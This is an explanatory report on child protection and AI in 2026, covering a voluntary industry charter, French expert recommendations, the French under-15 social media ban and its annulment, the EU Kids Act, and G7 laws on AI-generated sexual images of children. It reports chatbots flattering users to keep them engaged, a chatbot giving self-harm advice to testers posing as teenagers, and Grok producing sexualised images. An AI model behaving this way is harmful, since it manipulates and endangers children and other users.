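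- Companies accept shared principles for AI that is safe and suited to a child's age.
- They test their systems before release "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant).
- They support a research programme on AI and children, in which the research teams control their own conclusions.
- The programme publishes its findings, including negative or inconclusive ones.

*Enfants et IA* (2026), an article in Le Courrier de France, reports the promise about testing. The online newspaper is written entirely by AI, so its reporting needs some caution, but the article quotes the charter directly on this point.

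The research commitments are the most specific. A company that pays for a study of its own product has an interest in the result, and might want to hide a study that found no benefit. It can't do that if researchers control their conclusions and publish whatever they find, but it may still be able to influence the research by choosing which data to share.

OpenAI pledged $2 million to the coalition's research network, for tools to measure the risks and opportunities of AI for children. Such tools would help, because researchers who define "dependence on a chatbot" differently will get different answers. But the sum is small for a worldwide programme. It might pay for several good surveys, but probably not for following thousands of children through adolescence, the best way to find out whether heavy use at 12 leads to problems at 17.

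The companies' commitments are voluntary, as EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) noted on the day of the launch. OpenAI's summary mentions safeguards for the research's independence, but no outside body to check whether companies follow the principles. In July, Guterres had proposed independent oversight and safety tests designed for children.

### Who signed

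Loupia reported on the morning of 10 November that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to the charter. OpenAI has confirmed that it did, but its announcement names no other company, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic did too or whether Google, Meta and xAI joined.

Whether xAI signed matters most, because Grok's images did so much to draw attention to the problem. A voluntary charter tends to attract companies, such as OpenAI, that already want to be known for protecting children. If xAI did not sign, the charter does nothing to change how it designs Grok.

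Dozens of countries supported a French declaration on AI and children the same day, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The forum heard that children must never be exposed to untested AI models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety, which the Élysée published on 9 November, is separate from the children's charter, so its list of signatories is not evidence of who signed the charter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. The French group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

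### Macron's promise of certification

On 9 November, the day before the charter appeared, Macron said AI companies would accept "le principe d'un pré-audit et d'une pré-certification" (the principle of a pre-audit and pre-certification), with a study of each model before it reached children. The charter is weaker than that. According to Le Courrier de France, it does not contain the word "certification", and the companies carry out the tests themselves. OpenAI's summary supports this account, as it mentions neither audits nor certification.

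Under the charter, a company tests its own chatbot and decides when a test is relevant. Certification, by contrast, normally means that someone other than the manufacturer examines a product and can refuse to approve it. If a child's car seat fails its crash test, for example, the manufacturer can't sell it as approved.

A company might reasonably decide that a tool for analysing tax law needs no tests for children. But the maker of a general chatbot can say it designed the product for adults even if millions of teenagers use it. The charter would protect children better if it required tests for any system that many children use.

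### What the experts recommended

The experts who reported to Macron on 10 November wanted governments to require more. Le Hénanff, the digital minister, had commissioned the study on 20 February, the day after Macron's speech in Delhi. She asked the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique (CIANum), a government advisory council on AI and digital technology, to carry it out and to pay particular attention to protecting minors online.

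In *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview published by France's national research centre (CNRS), co-chair Serena Villata traces the work to a debate about digital technology and democracy that Macron opened in late 2025. The work's timing also suggests a link with the speech.

The commission had nine members, including psychiatrists, lawyers, an economist and a neuropsychologist. One of them, Marc Faddoul, co-founded AI Forensics, which had published Bouchaud's study of Grok. The commission held 55 hearings with doctors, researchers, companies, regulators and children's charities, according to *Protéger sans empêcher* by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique.

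The title means "protecting without preventing", and the experts did not recommend keeping young people away from AI. They thought AI could help young people learn if companies designed it well, but they believed the burden of protection should not fall on users or the people around them. The G7 texts had a different emphasis and gave parents a large role.

They made 18 recommendations. The most important for children appear in Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) and in an AFP article, Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026):

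- Companies could not put a consumer generative AI system on the market until specialists from several fields had assessed its risks. Independent evaluation would continue after release.
- Systems open to minors would have to offer a high level of protection, with stronger filters and a block on dangerous requests.
- The law would strictly limit excessive flattery and human-like behaviour, starting when companies design a system.
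- The authorities would act more firmly against people who use AI to create sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.
- Regulators and approved researchers would get access to data on how companies train their models, how people use them and how they make money.
- Schools would teach children about AI from an early age.

The first recommendation resembles the certification Macron had described. Specialists from several fields would notice different faults. An engineer might find that a user can bypass a filter by rephrasing a question, while a psychiatrist might see that the chatbot's sympathetic answers encourage a teenager to stop seeing friends. Evaluation after release is also necessary because companies often change their models, so a product that was safe in March may behave differently in June.

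But checks before release would delay useful products as well as harmful ones, and would be a greater burden for a small company than for OpenAI. The experts wanted these checks for all consumer generative AI, not only products that children use. A government could reduce the burden by requiring a full assessment only for services with many young users or features such as romantic role-play, and a shorter one for the rest.

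Access to data would fill a gap in the November charter. Researchers would no longer have to rely on a company's goodwill to study its chatbot's responses to children.

### Why the experts wanted limits on flattery

Chatbots often agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. The experts cited a study of eleven models in which the models took the user's side far more often than people did, including when the user described doing something harmful. Users who got this approval wanted to come back, according to Le Courrier de France. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

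The strongest argument for a rule instead of a voluntary promise is that a company that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree may lose some users to a competitor that hasn't. A law would apply to both companies. The recommendation would also do for chatbots some of what the G7 ministers wanted for recommendation systems in May, before the leaders left out the sentence on maximising minors' attention.

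Raphaël Gaillard, a psychiatrist who co-chaired the commission, told AFP that people don't acquire skills they hand over to AI. He thought this was a problem for everyone, especially the young. By this argument, a 12-year-old who always asks a chatbot to write letters may never learn to write one, while an adult who asks for one may only lose some practice.

### How strong was their evidence?

Some of the figures published with the report are weaker than they sound. The CIANum says that using chatbots for writing would reduce "cognitive amplitude" by 55 percent, citing researchers at MIT. Le Courrier de France found that the study used electrodes to measure signals between areas of the brain while 54 adults in Boston wrote for 20 minutes. Those signals differed by "up to" 55 percent between two of the groups. The study included no children and did not measure a loss of ability, and its authors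 rejected the word "damage".

The CIANum also says that 92 percent of adolescents admit to spending more time than they want on these tools. That figure comes from a survey that asked 764 young users about four types of tool and counted anyone who overused at least one. For ChatGPT and similar chatbots alone, the figure was 45 percent. According to the report, this was not a clinical measure. Another figure, that 10.6 percent of French pupils are dependent on AI, is based on about eleven of the 107 people questioned.

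Even 45 percent would be a lot of teenagers, but these figures can't show whether chatbots weaken children's minds or how many children are addicted to them. They are a better reason for more research than for a ban.

The experts had more direct evidence that products can fail to protect children. They cited a test in which a campaign group posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and received advice on self-harm within two minutes. Other researchers had not reviewed the test, and it doesn't measure how often real children get such answers, but even a few clear failures show that the safeguards don't always work.

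They also described the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued. Character.AI later announced, without waiting for a law, that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was responsible.

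The commission dealt separately with sexual deepfakes and what it called an unprecedented explosion of synthetic child abuse material, according to the CIANum report's table of contents. It also repeated CCDH's estimate for Grok.

### From a call for bans to a law

Macron told Les Echos that France must ban uses of AI that put children at risk, which went further than the charter. He left open the most difficult question, which is how serious the risk must be and who decides. A law would have to settle this because almost any technology carries some risk for children. Banning a toy that talks about sex to a five-year-old would be easy to defend, but a ban on chatbots that sometimes give a 16-year-old bad advice would cover nearly all chatbots.

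The remark does not appear to have led to a French ban by early December, less than a month later, and the products he seemed to have in mind were still reaching families. On 3 December, *Jouets dopés à l'IA* (Copin, 2026) reported a warning from the charity e-Enfance about AI toys and dolls before Christmas. The experts had devoted a section of the report to AI toys, citing tests in which some toys told the user where to find knives or talked about sex.

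Some of what Macron wanted to ban is already illegal. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age and distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This might cover a companion app that manipulates a lonely 13-year-old into harming herself. But a regulator would have to prove the distortion and the harm, usually after the product was on sale. The experts thought existing law covered the risks of generative AI only partially and fit them poorly.

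France would also find it difficult to introduce compulsory checks alone. Companies sell AI products across the EU's single market under the common rules of the AI Act, so a separate French approval system could conflict with EU law. Macron was already seeking a European age limit for social media, and rules on chatbots are also more likely to come from the EU. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with European policymakers on the planned EU Kids Act. It wanted such laws to include protective settings by default, tools for parents, regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability".

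### The year-end assessment

At Evian, the leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026. The October meeting fulfilled the first part of that request. The Japanese account describes it as a follow-up to the summit, but does not call it the assessment or give a date for one. France could still organise a review before 31 December, or decide that the October discussion was enough.

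If France does treat the October meeting as the review, the public has learned very little from it. 春夏冬 reports what Japan told the meeting and what France proposed, but it gives no findings on whether companies had introduced age assurance, made their chatbots safer for minors or removed abuse images more quickly.

The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, while Macron was presenting his plans on AI. Their statement, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (France Diplomatie, 2026), opens with Ukraine. The digital ministers were mainly responsible for acting on the leaders' request, so a review of progress on children's safety would more naturally come from them.

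## What became of the ban on social media for under-15s?

The ban was the only specific measure Macron had named in Delhi, and it never took effect. The French parliament passed it on 21 July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down as unconstitutional on 14 August, eighteen days before it was due to start. In September France sent a milder draft to the European Commission, and the Commission proposed an age limit for the whole EU. In early December the Commission had still not decided whether the new French law could go ahead.

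### Two versions of the bill

Laure Miller, a member of the National Assembly, proposed the bill after an Assembly inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on draft laws, reviewed it in January. At that stage, the bill combined a ban for under-15s with a digital curfew for older teenagers.

Deputies debated the ban on 26 January, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026), and then passed the bill by 130 votes to 21. About a quarter of the 577 deputies voted for or against it. The text the deputies adopted also required promotions for social networks to carry a warning that the networks were dangerous products for under-15s.

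The Senate was more cautious. Its committee thought that a flat ban might violate children's constitutional rights and that it ignored parents' authority, according to a Senate summary. The Conseil d'État had already raised both points. The senators therefore wrote a two-tier version that barred under-15s from platforms listed as harmful but let them use other networks with a parent's permission.

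On 6 July the European Commission replied that parts of this version encroached on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), as RTL's *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux avant 15 ans* (2026) reported. The role the text gave to Arcom, the French media regulator, also raised questions, according to Clubic's *Bruxelles retoque la loi sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026), and France had until 10 August to respond.

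A joint committee of the two houses then had to agree on a final text. According to the Sénat's record, its chair told members that they were trying to avoid breaking either EU law or the French constitution. He found the Commission's opinion on the EU law question somewhat ambiguous.

The committee went back to a flat ban. Article 1 of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs des risques* bans under-15s from using any social network provided by an online platform. It exempts online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and platforms for free software or open-source educational projects. The committee added the last exemption to spare sites such as Scratch, where children make and share animated stories.

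Parliament adopted the law on 21 July. The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from 1 January 2027, according to Luo (2026), in *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令*. Parliament had dealt with the Commission's objection by removing the two tiers, but the Senate had used those tiers to address the constitutional objection.

### Why France could set an age and little else

The DSA sets the same rules for online platforms throughout the EU, and member states can't add their own duties on the matters it covers. France had already run into this limit with a 2023 law that required social networks to refuse users under 15. It could never apply that law, as the French government (2026) acknowledged in its written defence of the new one.

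A member state may, however, set a minimum age for using social networks. The 2026 law therefore banned children from the networks and imposed no duty on the companies. The government expected EU law to do the rest:

1. French law would make it illegal for under-15s to use social networks.
2. Under the DSA, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, platforms would have to enforce that age limit by checking users' ages.
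3. The Commission would supervise the largest platforms. National regulators would supervise the others, with Arcom responsible for those based in France.

This was a clever way to get age checks without mandating them. But it meant France could not write its own rules on how platforms should check ages, handle the data, or get a parent's consent.

### The government's case for the ban

The government relied heavily on a review by ANSES, the French health and safety agency, of more than a thousand studies. ANSES found that social networks harm adolescents' health by disrupting their sleep, encouraging them to compare themselves with others and exposing them to violent content and bullying. It also found that people became less dissatisfied with their bodies after they used the networks less or stopped using them, which suggests that the networks had contributed to their dissatisfaction.

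Some of the government's other figures are less persuasive. A simulation suggested that excessive use in adolescence could lead to almost 600,000 extra episodes of depression over the lifetimes of French people born between 1990 and 2012. That number depends on the model's assumptions and concerns only excessive use, while the law would also have banned children from using Instagram for ten minutes a day. The government also cited a study in which TikTok recommended 4,343 percent more videos related to eating disorders to users who had such a disorder than to healthy users. This is a good reason to worry about what TikTok recommends to people who are already ill, but it doesn't show that TikTok made them ill.

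The other argument for the ban was safety. PHAROS, the French police platform for reporting illegal content, had nearly 44,000 items of child sexual abuse material removed at source. The government said that social networks put children in contact with abusers and criminal gangs. A ban could reduce that contact, but it would do little about the abuse material.

The government also explained why milder measures would not be enough. French law already requires parents to agree before a child opens an account, because a minor can't sign a contract alone, but that had not prevented the harm. Parents also differ widely in how they supervise their children. In a 2024 Arcom survey, half blocked some apps or sites and only a third monitored what their children did online. Among children aged 9 to 11, 73 percent of those from less educated households spent more than two hours a day on screens, against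 39 percent of those from more educated ones. A rule that depends on parents will therefore protect some children much better than others.

This is the best argument for a uniform age limit. We don't let parents decide whether a shop may sell cigarettes to their 12-year-old, and the government likewise compared social media to alcohol and tobacco.

The government argued that banning only the worst networks would not work either, because children would move to others that were just as harmful. It said this had happened with pornography, where some users went to smaller sites after the largest became harder to reach.

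### The challengers' case against it

Two groups of left-wing deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, La France Insoumise on 23 July and the Socialists on 24 July. One of the Socialists, Arthur Delaporte, had reported Grok's deepfakes to prosecutors in January, so some opposition to the ban came from people who took online abuse seriously.

Both groups contested only Article 1. La France Insoumise (LFI, 2026) called it a generalised ban and relied on the Council's June 2020 decision that freedom of expression includes access to online services. The Socialists (PS, 2026) accepted that the constitution requires the law to protect children's health and safety, but objected to a ban that was "généralisée et absolue" (general and absolute).

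The deputies made these main points:

- The ban treated all social networks alike, whatever their features and risks, although parliament could have chosen less restrictive measures.
- Parents lost the right to decide that a particular service was good for their child.
- Platforms would have to check everyone's age, but the law did not regulate how they handled such sensitive data.
- The law was too vague. The Socialists complained that it set no penalties and left unclear whether it covered sites with minor social features.

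The government had a fair answer to the complaint about penalties, since the DSA already provides them. Its answer on milder measures was partly that France had no legal power to make platforms switch off harmful features, because only the EU could. This may be correct, but it is an odd defence of a ban, because a 13-year-old loses just as much freedom whether parliament rejected a milder rule or had no power to pass one.

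### How the Council reached its decision

In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the Conseil constitutionnel began with Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which protects the free communication of ideas. It held that because online services now matter so much to democratic life, this right includes the freedom to use them and to speak on them, a freedom the ban took from under-15s.

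Parliament may limit the freedom, but the limit must be suitable, necessary and proportionate to its aim. Generally, a measure is suitable if it helps achieve the aim, necessary if nothing milder would work as well, and proportionate if the good it does justifies the freedom people lose.

The Council had no quarrel with the aim. Protecting younger children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting their access to social networks. But the ban went too far in two respects:

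- **It covered too many services.** Parliament had not made the ban depend on a service's features, its content, its dangers or its lack of safeguards. The few exceptions left out sites for sharing hobbies or helping one another, communication apps, and games with strong social features. The ban could therefore apply to services whose risks nobody had established.
- **It covered every child under 15 in the same way.** Parents could not lift the ban, narrow it or allow a particular service, even if they knew the risks. Nobody would consider the child's age, maturity or family situation.

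The Council concluded from these faults that the ban was not suitable, necessary or proportionate, without assessing the three requirements separately.

The Council also found a breach of the right to privacy. A network has to ask everyone, including adults, for proof of age in order to keep out children under 15. Parliament had set no conditions or limits on how people would prove their age. The government had argued that this was a matter for EU law, but the Council did not accept that this excused the omission.

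The Constitutional Council struck down only Article 1, which contained the ban. It did not examine the rest of the law, so UK Human Rights Blog's *French Constitutional Council rules that measures to protect minors from social media* (2026) lists the result as "partial non-conformity". But the ban was the part Macron cared about, and RTL's *Un revers politique pour Emmanuel Macron* (2026) called the ruling a political setback for him.

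The Council and the government disagreed most sharply about what the ban covered. The government had said that private messages, most online games and many discussion forums would remain open to under-15s. It argued that every network within the ban recommended content or other users, and that researchers had shown such recommendations could harm adolescents.

The Council had the stronger argument here. The legal definition covers services where users can "discover" other users and content, which includes both a knitting site that suggests another pattern and an app that keeps showing a depressed girl videos about self-harm. The research the government cited is mostly about services like the app. The government had a stronger case about parents, because it had evidence, which the Council did not discuss, that leaving the decision to them protects children unequally.

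### What a narrower law would need

The Council did not rule out an age limit of 15. From its objections, a new law would probably have to do three things:

- Limit the ban to services or features with established risks.
- Let informed parents authorise at least some services for their child.
- Set conditions and limits on how users prove their age.

The Council did not promise that such a law would pass. France might also lack the power to write it, since the Commission had told the government that national laws must not impose duties on platforms concerning age checks or parental consent. The government had warned the Council in August that if France had to regulate age checks to set an age limit, it would have to break EU law or give up the limit.

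### The revised French draft

On the day of the ruling, Macron asked his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, for a legally stronger text that respected both the Council's decision and EU law. The Élysée wanted parliament to pass it "by spring 2027" (John, 2026, *Slap to Macron, ban on social media for under 15s*). Macron's second and last term ends in May 2027.

He announced on 14 September that France had sent a new draft to the Commission. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 could use social networks if their parents agreed, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. Leduc (2026) explained in *Écrans des adolescents* that the government now also wanted to remove addictive features instead of blocking whole platforms.

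This answers two of the Council's objections, but it is hard to reconcile with what the government told the Council a month earlier, in August. It said then that banning networks according to their features would intrude on the DSA and would be unworkable because the features change constantly. Macron asked his ministers to find a "voie de passage" (a way through) between the constitution and EU law. He said "Nous irons au bout" (we will see it through), according to Yaktu's *La France relance son projet d’interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026).

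The Commission may make France delay its ban. In October it told Austria, which wanted to ban social networks for under-14s, to delay its law by at least a year so that the EU could adopt common rules. Loupia (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs*, noted that the Commission was applying this delay to all competing national plans and that nothing guaranteed an exception for France. A decision on the French draft is due in mid-December. If France also has to wait a year, Macron will have left office before his ban can start.

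### The Commission's own proposal

Macron also called for a European ban in September, and the Commission was already preparing one. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had received a report from an expert panel in July. In a leaked draft quoted in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* (Scott, 2026), the Commission reasoned that EU law "does not specify a minimum age" for risky services.

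The Commission presented the EU Kids Act on 17 September, according to Boero (2026), in *L'UE veut interdire les réseaux sociaux aux mineurs*. Some headlines described it as a ban for under-13s and others as one for under-15s. Both are partly right, because the rules change with age:

| Age | Social media and video platforms |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account |
| 13 and 14 | A restricted "mini account" that a parent sets up |
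| 15 and over | Their own account |

The revised French draft uses nearly the same ages as the Commission's proposal, but the proposal covers much more than the French ban did. Euronews' *EU Kids act* (2026) lists limits on infinite scrolling, push notifications and contact from strangers, and says that games, app stores and AI chatbots would have to be safe by design. Von der Leyen also wanted to keep under-13s away from chatbots, according to ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026). Such a law would therefore come closer to Macron's pledge about "AI and digital abuse" than his own ban, which did not cover chatbots.

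An EU law would also solve France's legal problem, because it can both impose duties on platforms and regulate age checks. The Court of Justice of the EU would normally judge disputes about it, instead of the French Constitutional Council. But that court also protects freedom of expression, so opponents could raise many of the same objections there.

EU ministers debated the proposal on 20 November. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found that nearly all of them welcomed its aims and most wanted an age limit. Estonia was clearly opposed. Its culture minister, Heidy Purga, said that clever children would get round a ban and that some found support only on the internet. The Dutch representative admitted that an age limit restricts freedom but thought it justified until the platforms were safe.

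The mini accounts divided the ministers more. Germany liked the gradual approach. Austria feared that it would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands pointed out that not every child has the same help at home. The French government had made much the same argument to the Constitutional Council, but the Council struck down the French ban partly because parents could not authorise anything. The clear limit without exceptions that Poland and Denmark prefer might therefore be unconstitutional as a French law.

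The European Parliament must also agree. Its members had earlier called for a minimum age of 16, according to Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

By 4 December Ireland, which was chairing the ministers' negotiations, had proposed its first changes. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026) published the draft. It would close social networks and video platforms for at least eight hours every night to anyone who had not proved they were over 18, including adults who refused an age check.

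Ireland would also have chatbot companies send parents an early warning when a child shows signs of serious risk, such as suicidal thoughts. The Commission had proposed that companies should not normally use a minor's past conversations in later ones, but Ireland would make an exception in these cases. A warning might save a child whose parents had noticed nothing. But Meineck objects that a child with violent parents might stop asking for help if the chatbot could report to them.

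The negotiators have barely addressed the hardest questions, including the age limit, how to check ages and which services to cover. To open a mini account, adults would have to prove online that they have custody of the child, and no system for doing that exists yet.

### What the countries in Macron's "club" have done

Greece has gone furthest of the three countries Macron named in Delhi. Its law is due to take effect in January 2027, according to Ströbele Romero. It isn't clear how this fits with the one-year delay the Commission wants for national laws.

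By May, Spain had put forward plans to ban social media for under-16s (The Next Web, 2026). In November it was asking for the right to set a higher age than the rest of the EU. Von der Leyen had left that possibility open in July, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, but the Commission now wants the same age across the EU. Unless Spain persuades it otherwise, the country may have to give up its limit of 16.

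India's government had announced only talks with social media companies about age limits, and its June roadmap with France contains no ban.

Britain, which Macron had not named, has left the EU, so unlike France it can set an age limit and order platforms to enforce it in the same law. AFP's June report that Britain was banning social media for under-16s is good evidence of the government's policy, but it doesn't show that a ban was already in force.

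## Which laws in G7 countries forbid sexual images of children made with AI?

All seven G7 countries can punish someone who turns a real child's photograph into an explicit image and publishes it. Their laws differ much more on images of children who do not exist and on companies that supply the tools. The EU has banned such tools since 2 December 2026. The United States, Canada and Japan rely mainly on laws against the people who make or share the images.

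In May, the G7 ministers wrote that creating, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "is illegal across G7 countries". This is true of recordings of real abuse, but the countries' laws differ on what else counts as CSAM. Making a realistic picture of an invented child can be punishable by up to ten years in prison in Britain, while keeping one can be legal in Japan.

| | Law as of | Wholly synthetic image | Supplying the tool | Removal by platforms | Maximum penalties |
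|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | December 2026 | Crime if realistic, but members may exempt some private use | Banned | Promptly after notice, no fixed time | Tool: €35 million or 7% of turnover. Platform: 6% of turnover |
| France | End of 2025, plus EU rules | Crime to make or possess | EU ban | 24 hours after a police order | 7 years for sharing online, 5 for possession |
| Germany | End of 2025, plus EU rules | Possession a crime if the child is under 14, but not from 14 to 17 | EU ban | EU rule | Under 14: 10 years for sharing, 5 for possession |
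| Italy | End of 2025, plus EU rules | Crime if made using images of minors | EU ban | EU rule | 8 years for making, 2 for possession |
| UK | Early 2026 | Crime to make or possess | New offence before parliament | Swiftly, no fixed time | 10 years for making or sharing, 5 for possession |
| US (federal) | End of 2025 | Crime if obscene, but the constitution may protect possession at home | No specific ban | 48 hours after a valid request, for images of real people | 20 years for sharing, usually 10 for possession |
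| Canada | End of 2025; bill as of November 2026 | Crime, with a narrow private exception | No specific ban | No general deadline; 24 hours under the bill | 14 years for making or sharing, 10 for possession |
| Japan | End of 2025 | Not child pornography unless it depicts a real child | No specific ban | Decision within 7 days, but no duty to remove | 5 years for sharing publicly, 1 for possession |

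### Images of children who do not exist

An image generator can turn a written description into a realistic picture of a child whom nobody has ever photographed. The main reason for banning CSAM is that it records the abuse of a child and prolongs the harm each time someone shares it. That reason doesn't apply directly to such a picture. EU lawmakers gave another reason in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. They argued that even wholly synthetic material risks "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children".

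Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, including those made with AI. The Act treats them like real photographs, and prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. A separate offence from 2009 covers drawings and cartoons, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

Canada's Criminal Code also covers sexual images of anyone "depicted as" under 18. But in *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for material, such as diaries and sketches, that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. A picture from a chatbot probably doesn't fall under this exception, because a company's system produced it and the company may hold a copy.

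American law is the most complicated because the First Amendment protects much offensive speech. In 1996 Congress banned images that merely appear to show a minor in sexual conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that such images record no crime and that making them creates no victims. It left alone the ban on altered photographs of real, identifiable children, which do harm those children's interests.

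Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene images of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but prosecutors have to prove, among other things, that an image is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The Supreme Court also held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of generating thousands of obscene images of children. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed against the dismissal.

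The argument in *Ashcroft* that computer-generated images have no victims is weaker for AI than it was for the computer graphics of 2002. Image generators are trained on photographs, and Stanford researchers found in 2023 that a widely used training dataset contained links to real abuse images. If a model learned from those images, its pictures derive partly from the abuse of real children. But prosecutors would find it very hard to trace a particular picture to a particular child.

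Japan's law on child pornography protects only real children. In 2020 its Supreme Court upheld a conviction for computer graphics based on photographs of real girls, so a sexual image of a real child is illegal even if it is drawn or generated. If the child is invented, police must use the general obscenity law, which covers sharing but not private possession.

EU countries currently follow a 2011 directive that covers "realistic images" of children. It lets governments exempt images that a person makes and keeps privately, if no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. Germany makes it a crime to possess a realistic synthetic image of a child under 14, but for those aged 14 to 17 the possession offence covers only material that shows a real event. Italy punishes virtual images made with pictures of minors, with penalties a third lower than for real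 images. France punishes any pornographic "representation" of a minor.

This should change under a new directive that negotiators for the EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on in June 2026. According to ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*, its updated definition clearly covers AI-generated material, even when someone produces it for personal use. The directive also gives victims longer to report abuse, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains. But a directive works through national law, so a German prosecutor can't charge anyone under the new definition until Germany changes its criminal code.

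### Liability for the tool

The EU's ban on tools can apply when a company releases its product, before anyone has made an image with it. The amended AI Act covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a company may not supply an AI system in either of these situations:

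- The company intends the system to produce such material, as the makers of "nudification" apps do.
- The company has some other purpose, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second rule could apply to a general chatbot like Grok. Many X users got sexualised images from it with plain requests, so Grok's maker could hardly argue that the result was unforeseeable, and the dispute would be about its safeguards.

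EU lawmakers listed examples of these measures in the regulation, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. This is a sensible standard, since no filter is perfect and a company should have to improve its own as the industry improves. But lawyers could still dispute whether a company has done enough if its chatbot refuses 9,990 out of 10,000 requests and produces undressed images of ten children.

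Bans on CSAM can also make it illegal to test whether a model will produce it, because a successful test creates CSAM. The EU rule allows such tests where national law does. In November 2025, the British government proposed a similar exception for testers it authorises. US federal law had no comparable exception at the end of 2025, which gives American companies a reason to avoid testing their own models thoroughly.

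The AI Act mostly doesn't cover private users. Its ban on using a system to make such images applies only to a "deployer", a term the Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. A photographer who sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a man who makes them at home for his own purposes isn't, and is instead subject to his country's criminal law.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office alone will generally supervise a system when the same corporate group built the underlying general-purpose model, so it would probably handle a new case about Grok. The ban can't apply to the images Grok made in January because it took effect eleven months later.

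Enforcement had barely begun in early December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which seemed to be gone, was governed by Estonian law. Together, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but the Estonian case suggests that sites governed by an EU country's law are easier to close.

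The Commission is trying to stop visitors from reaching the others. On the first day it used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. A site's owner may be able to ignore a foreign fine, but will find it harder to manage without search engines and advertising.

The June directive would also make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for making CSAM, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). In Britain, the government's Crime and Policing Bill, which was before the House of Lords in early 2026, contained a similar offence with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The British offence covers tools made or adapted for this purpose, such as a model trained further on abuse images. It would not clearly apply to a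 general chatbot with poor safeguards.

The United States, Canada and Japan had no specific national ban on supplying these tools. The American lawsuits against xAI rely on consumer protection law and other general rules. If the plaintiffs win, the effect could be similar to the EU's ban, because a court may decide that selling an image tool without ordinary safeguards is itself unlawful. But such lawsuits take years, and each company can argue that its own case is different.

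### Removal deadlines

Among the laws already in force, the US Take It Down Act has the clearest deadline. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. President Trump signed the act in May 2025, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules.

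The Act covers realistic AI fakes as well as real photographs. But someone has to request removal, and the image has to show an identifiable person, so requests can't be made for images of invented children. A different federal law requires companies to report any CSAM they find, but not to look for it.

The EU's DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing illegal content, but a platform that learns of such content must act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of turnover for breaching their duties. In France, a host must remove CSAM within 24 hours of a police order. A separate EU proposal would oblige companies to detect, report and remove abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026) noted in June that the Commission was still pressing for faster progress on the proposal.

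British law requires platforms to remove illegal content "swiftly". In February 2026 the government said it would set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent. Japan is the most lenient of the seven. Since April 2025 its largest platforms have had to respond to removal requests within about a week, but they can refuse.

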